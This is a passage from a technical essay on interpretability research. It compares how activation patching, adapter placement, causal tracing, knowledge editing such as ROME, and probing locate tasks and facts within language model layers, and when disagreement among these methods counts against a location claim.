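Adapters in the deepest layers did the least harm but barely helped. Labiosa and colleagues conclude that adapters do the most damage in the layers that the other measures pick out, but their results support a weaker claim. In Phi-3.5, patching picked out layers 1 to 8, and adapters there lowered the score by about a point, while the worst window was layers 10 to 14. In Llama-3-8B, patching peaked at layer 1, and adapters in the window containing that layer did less harm than those in the next window up. Among the new adapters they trained later, those in Llama's layers 10 to 14 lowered the score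 by 12.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B failed the patching check, so it has no reliable causal peak to compare with.

Labiosa and colleagues propose "cascade disruption" to explain the harm. A patch inserts the exact clean state for one problem, whereas an adapter applies a learned correction to every input, including clean text that needs none, and all later layers then receive altered states. To test this, they ran clean problems through the models with and without adapters. The states were identical below the adapter and differed from the layer where it started through the last layer. The total change was largest for the earliest adapters.

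That is good evidence that the damage spreads upwards, but it doesn't explain the ranking. Adapters in layers 0 to 4 caused the largest total change, yet they did less harm than those in the middle. Across six windows per model, larger changes tended to go with lower accuracy, but none of the correlations (−0.43 to −0.66) was statistically significant. On MMLU, where the model gives only a short answer, nearly all the effects disappeared. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that the damage builds up over a long answer.

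The training itself may have caused some of the loss in accuracy. Adapters in all layers lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8 to 14 points, so they made the models worse at mathematics in general. Mistral lost between 4 and 19 points in every window, but when the researchers retrained one adapter with a learning rate five times lower, its loss became a gain of 0.13. They excluded Mistral for this reason, but too high a learning rate could also account for some of the harm in the other models. If so, the sweep shows where this particular training does least damage. It provides little evidence about where repair is possible, because almost no adapter repaired anything.

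The researchers made their predictions in advance, so the failed ones are informative. They expected windows away from the early layers to do less harm. They count this prediction as confirmed in Qwen and Llama but as failed in Phi-3.5, where no window clearly beat having no adapter. They had also found two properties of the unmodified model, one based on its weights and one on its gradients, that seemed to predict where adapters work. Based on these properties, layers 8 to 11 should have been the best place for an adapter in Qwen2.5-7B, but they were the worst.

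### A gain that came from cutting answers short

When Labiosa and colleagues allowed answers of up to 512 tokens, an adapter in layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5, trained with an extra term to keep the model's states stable, lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. In an earlier version of the same experiment, which stopped every answer after 100 tokens, the same adapter seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points. Many solutions hadn't reached their final line by then, and the scoring program counted them as empty.

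For example, suppose a model solves 80% of problems when it can finish, but finishes only half its solutions within the limit, so it scores 40%. An adapter shortens its solutions but makes them less accurate. Both figures are now 70%, so the model scores 49%. The adapter appears to add 9 points, but it lowers accuracy by 10 points when the model can finish.

The result for an adapter in layers 24 to 27 of Qwen2.5-7B changed in the same way, from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 7.5. A newly trained adapter in the same layers gained 0.3 points. The measured value of this one window therefore varied by 19 points depending on the length limit and the training run, more than the difference between any two windows of one model in the table above. Anyone who runs a layer sweep on written reasoning can check for this with little extra compute by scoring the saved models again with a longer limit.

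### Locating a fact and editing it

The same question came up earlier in research on factual knowledge. After tracing factual recall to the middle MLPs, Meng and colleagues used a method called ROME to make a small change to the weights of one MLP in that region, so that the model gave a new, false answer to a prompt about, say, Paris. ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

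Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly, traced each one, and edited it at several different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

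If tracing finds the stored fact, edits should work better at layers with a strong tracing effect. An edit's score is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

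Most of the variation behind the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's lower scores, since the average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other scores, including whether an edit carries over to rephrased prompts, and with other editing methods. The high scores may be their more important finding. An edit can succeed at almost any layer, including layers where tracing finds no sign of the fact, so a successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact is stored at the edited layer.

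### Do tracing and editing answer different questions?

Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They think tracing shows which states carry a fact during a forward pass, while editing shows where changing the weights can best alter the answer. A change in one layer could override what several others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

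This reply could excuse any disagreement, so it needs testing. Hase and colleagues began testing it with edits designed to resemble tracing more closely. In the closest version, they added the noise used in causal tracing to the subject's name, then trained the weights so that the model gave the right answer anyway. If the mismatch between questions were the whole explanation, tracing should have predicted this edit's success well. Tracing explained about 3% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone, compared with about 1.5% for other kinds of edit. Either the mismatch isn't the whole explanation, or even this edit still differs from tracing in some way that matters.

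Methods that measure the same thing should agree, and there is better evidence that they do. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared three ways to find the MLPs that matter for a fact in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. A gradient-based estimate and setting MLP outputs to zero both agreed closely with causal tracing, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. The best layers for editing also matched tracing in LLaDA (0.98), but much less in Dream (0.33), where edits worked well over a wider range of layers. Some of the agreement comes from averaging over windows of ten layers, which smooths all the curves, but this can't explain why only editing disagreed, and only in Dream.

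In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited every fact at every layer in three models. The best single layer for a whole dataset usually worked almost as well as the best layer for each fact. On the hardest dataset for GPT-2 XL, the single layer scored 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the best layer per fact and 0.69 for the layer chosen by tracing. The best layer to edit therefore seems to depend mainly on the model and much less on the fact. If it depended on where the model stores each fact, it should vary from fact to fact.

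The clearest case of an edit succeeding in an arbitrary place comes from *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), which studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to those heads made answers more truthful, and doing the same to random heads mostly didn't, which looks like well-controlled evidence of localization. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both worked nearly as well as retraining the attention outputs throughout the model. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone was enough, and none of the five had stood out in the probes.

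A random control can therefore give the wrong answer if the intervention is weak. The simple direction was calculated from the same activations that the probes used to select the heads, so it suited those heads better than others.

Location did help in some other studies. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) sought edits that would still hold when the fact was requested in another format or the model was retrained on related facts. They looked for the MLPs that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject, for instance in layers where a probe's accuracy at naming an athlete's sport rises quickly. Edits there were more robust than edits at sites chosen by tracing effects on the output, which often did no better than updating the whole model. An edit near the output can change the model's answer while leaving the old fact available in earlier layers, so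 measuring only the output can't distinguish the two kinds of site. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) removes knowledge of people from models that process images and text, and found that the MLPs with the strongest tracing effects were the best to update. Attention also had a strong tracing peak, but updating it removed almost nothing.

Some of the disagreement arises because tracing a single fact gives unstable results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the peak for the location of the Eiffel Tower was at layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. A measurement that shifts by up to eight layers when the wording changes can't predict much about a particular edit, even if the measurement and the edit depend on the same location.

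On balance, the reply is right that tracing and editing measure different things and that edits can succeed in places with no special role. But that difference doesn't explain all of the mismatch in Hase and colleagues' data. Unstable traces and uniformly high edit scores probably explain some of the rest.

### Reading, changing and using a state

Probes offer another possible way to define "location", and they don't always pick the same layers as interventions either. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) studied how Llama-3-8B distinguishes numbers with different numbers of digits. The distinction was clearest in the middle and late layers, but changing the hidden state along the direction that separates the categories shifted the model's confidence by 0.621 at layer 5 and by only 0.018 at layer 16.

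*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) offers an explanation based on multimodal models. A probe works best once the information is complete, while a change works best before the output word is settled and while enough layers remain to process the change. This explanation predicted the exact best layer for changing the output in one model and came within one layer in another, but it failed in a third, where changes worked best in late layers.

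A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends following a probe with an intervention.

### When disagreement counts against a location

Two results conflict only if they can't both be true of the same model, which depends on what the researcher claims about a layer.

| Claim about a layer | Evidence against it | Compatible with it |
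|---|---|---|
| The model needs this layer for the task | Accuracy survives several kinds of damage to the layer | An adapter or edit works better elsewhere |
| Restoring its state is enough to fix the answer | A random state fixes just as many answers | Removing the layer does no harm, because a backup exists |
| This is the best layer to edit | The best edit at another layer works better | Causal tracing peaks elsewhere |
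| The model does the task only here | An equally strong effect at another layer, with the same test | The information is also readable elsewhere |
| The layer is specific to reasoning | Equal damage to tasks without reasoning | Noise moves other layers further |

Labiosa and colleagues showed that a patching result is a poor guide to where an adapter should go, at least for noisy text and the training they used. By this standard, they didn't refute any claim about location. Wang and Veitch did refute the claim that truthfulness belongs to 16 particular heads. That claim rested on the success of edits to those heads, but edits to random heads worked equally well, so that success no longer supports it. Truthfulness could still have a location that some other test would find.

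Two findings about Qwen2.5-7B are compatible, though they could easily be read as disagreeing about which layers matter for reasoning. Nepal and colleagues found that the model's math performance collapses without layer 23. Labiosa and colleagues found that an adapter in layers 20 to 23 changed accuracy on noisy math problems by only 0.3 points, while one in layers 8 to 11 lowered it by 7.8 points. Removing a layer deletes everything it adds, while an adapter only adjusts it, so a layer can be indispensable and still tolerate a small change. If accuracy survived other kinds of damage to layer 23, that would weaken the claim that the model needs it.

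Even when two methods test the same claim and disagree, researchers usually can't tell which one is wrong, because nobody knows the true location in an ordinary model. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem for factual knowledge by building models in which researchers know which parameters encode the facts, so they can score a method against the right answer. No comparable test exists yet for reasoning across layers. Researchers could build one by training a model so that a known step of a calculation has to happen in chosen layers, then counting how often patching, removal and probing each identify those layers.
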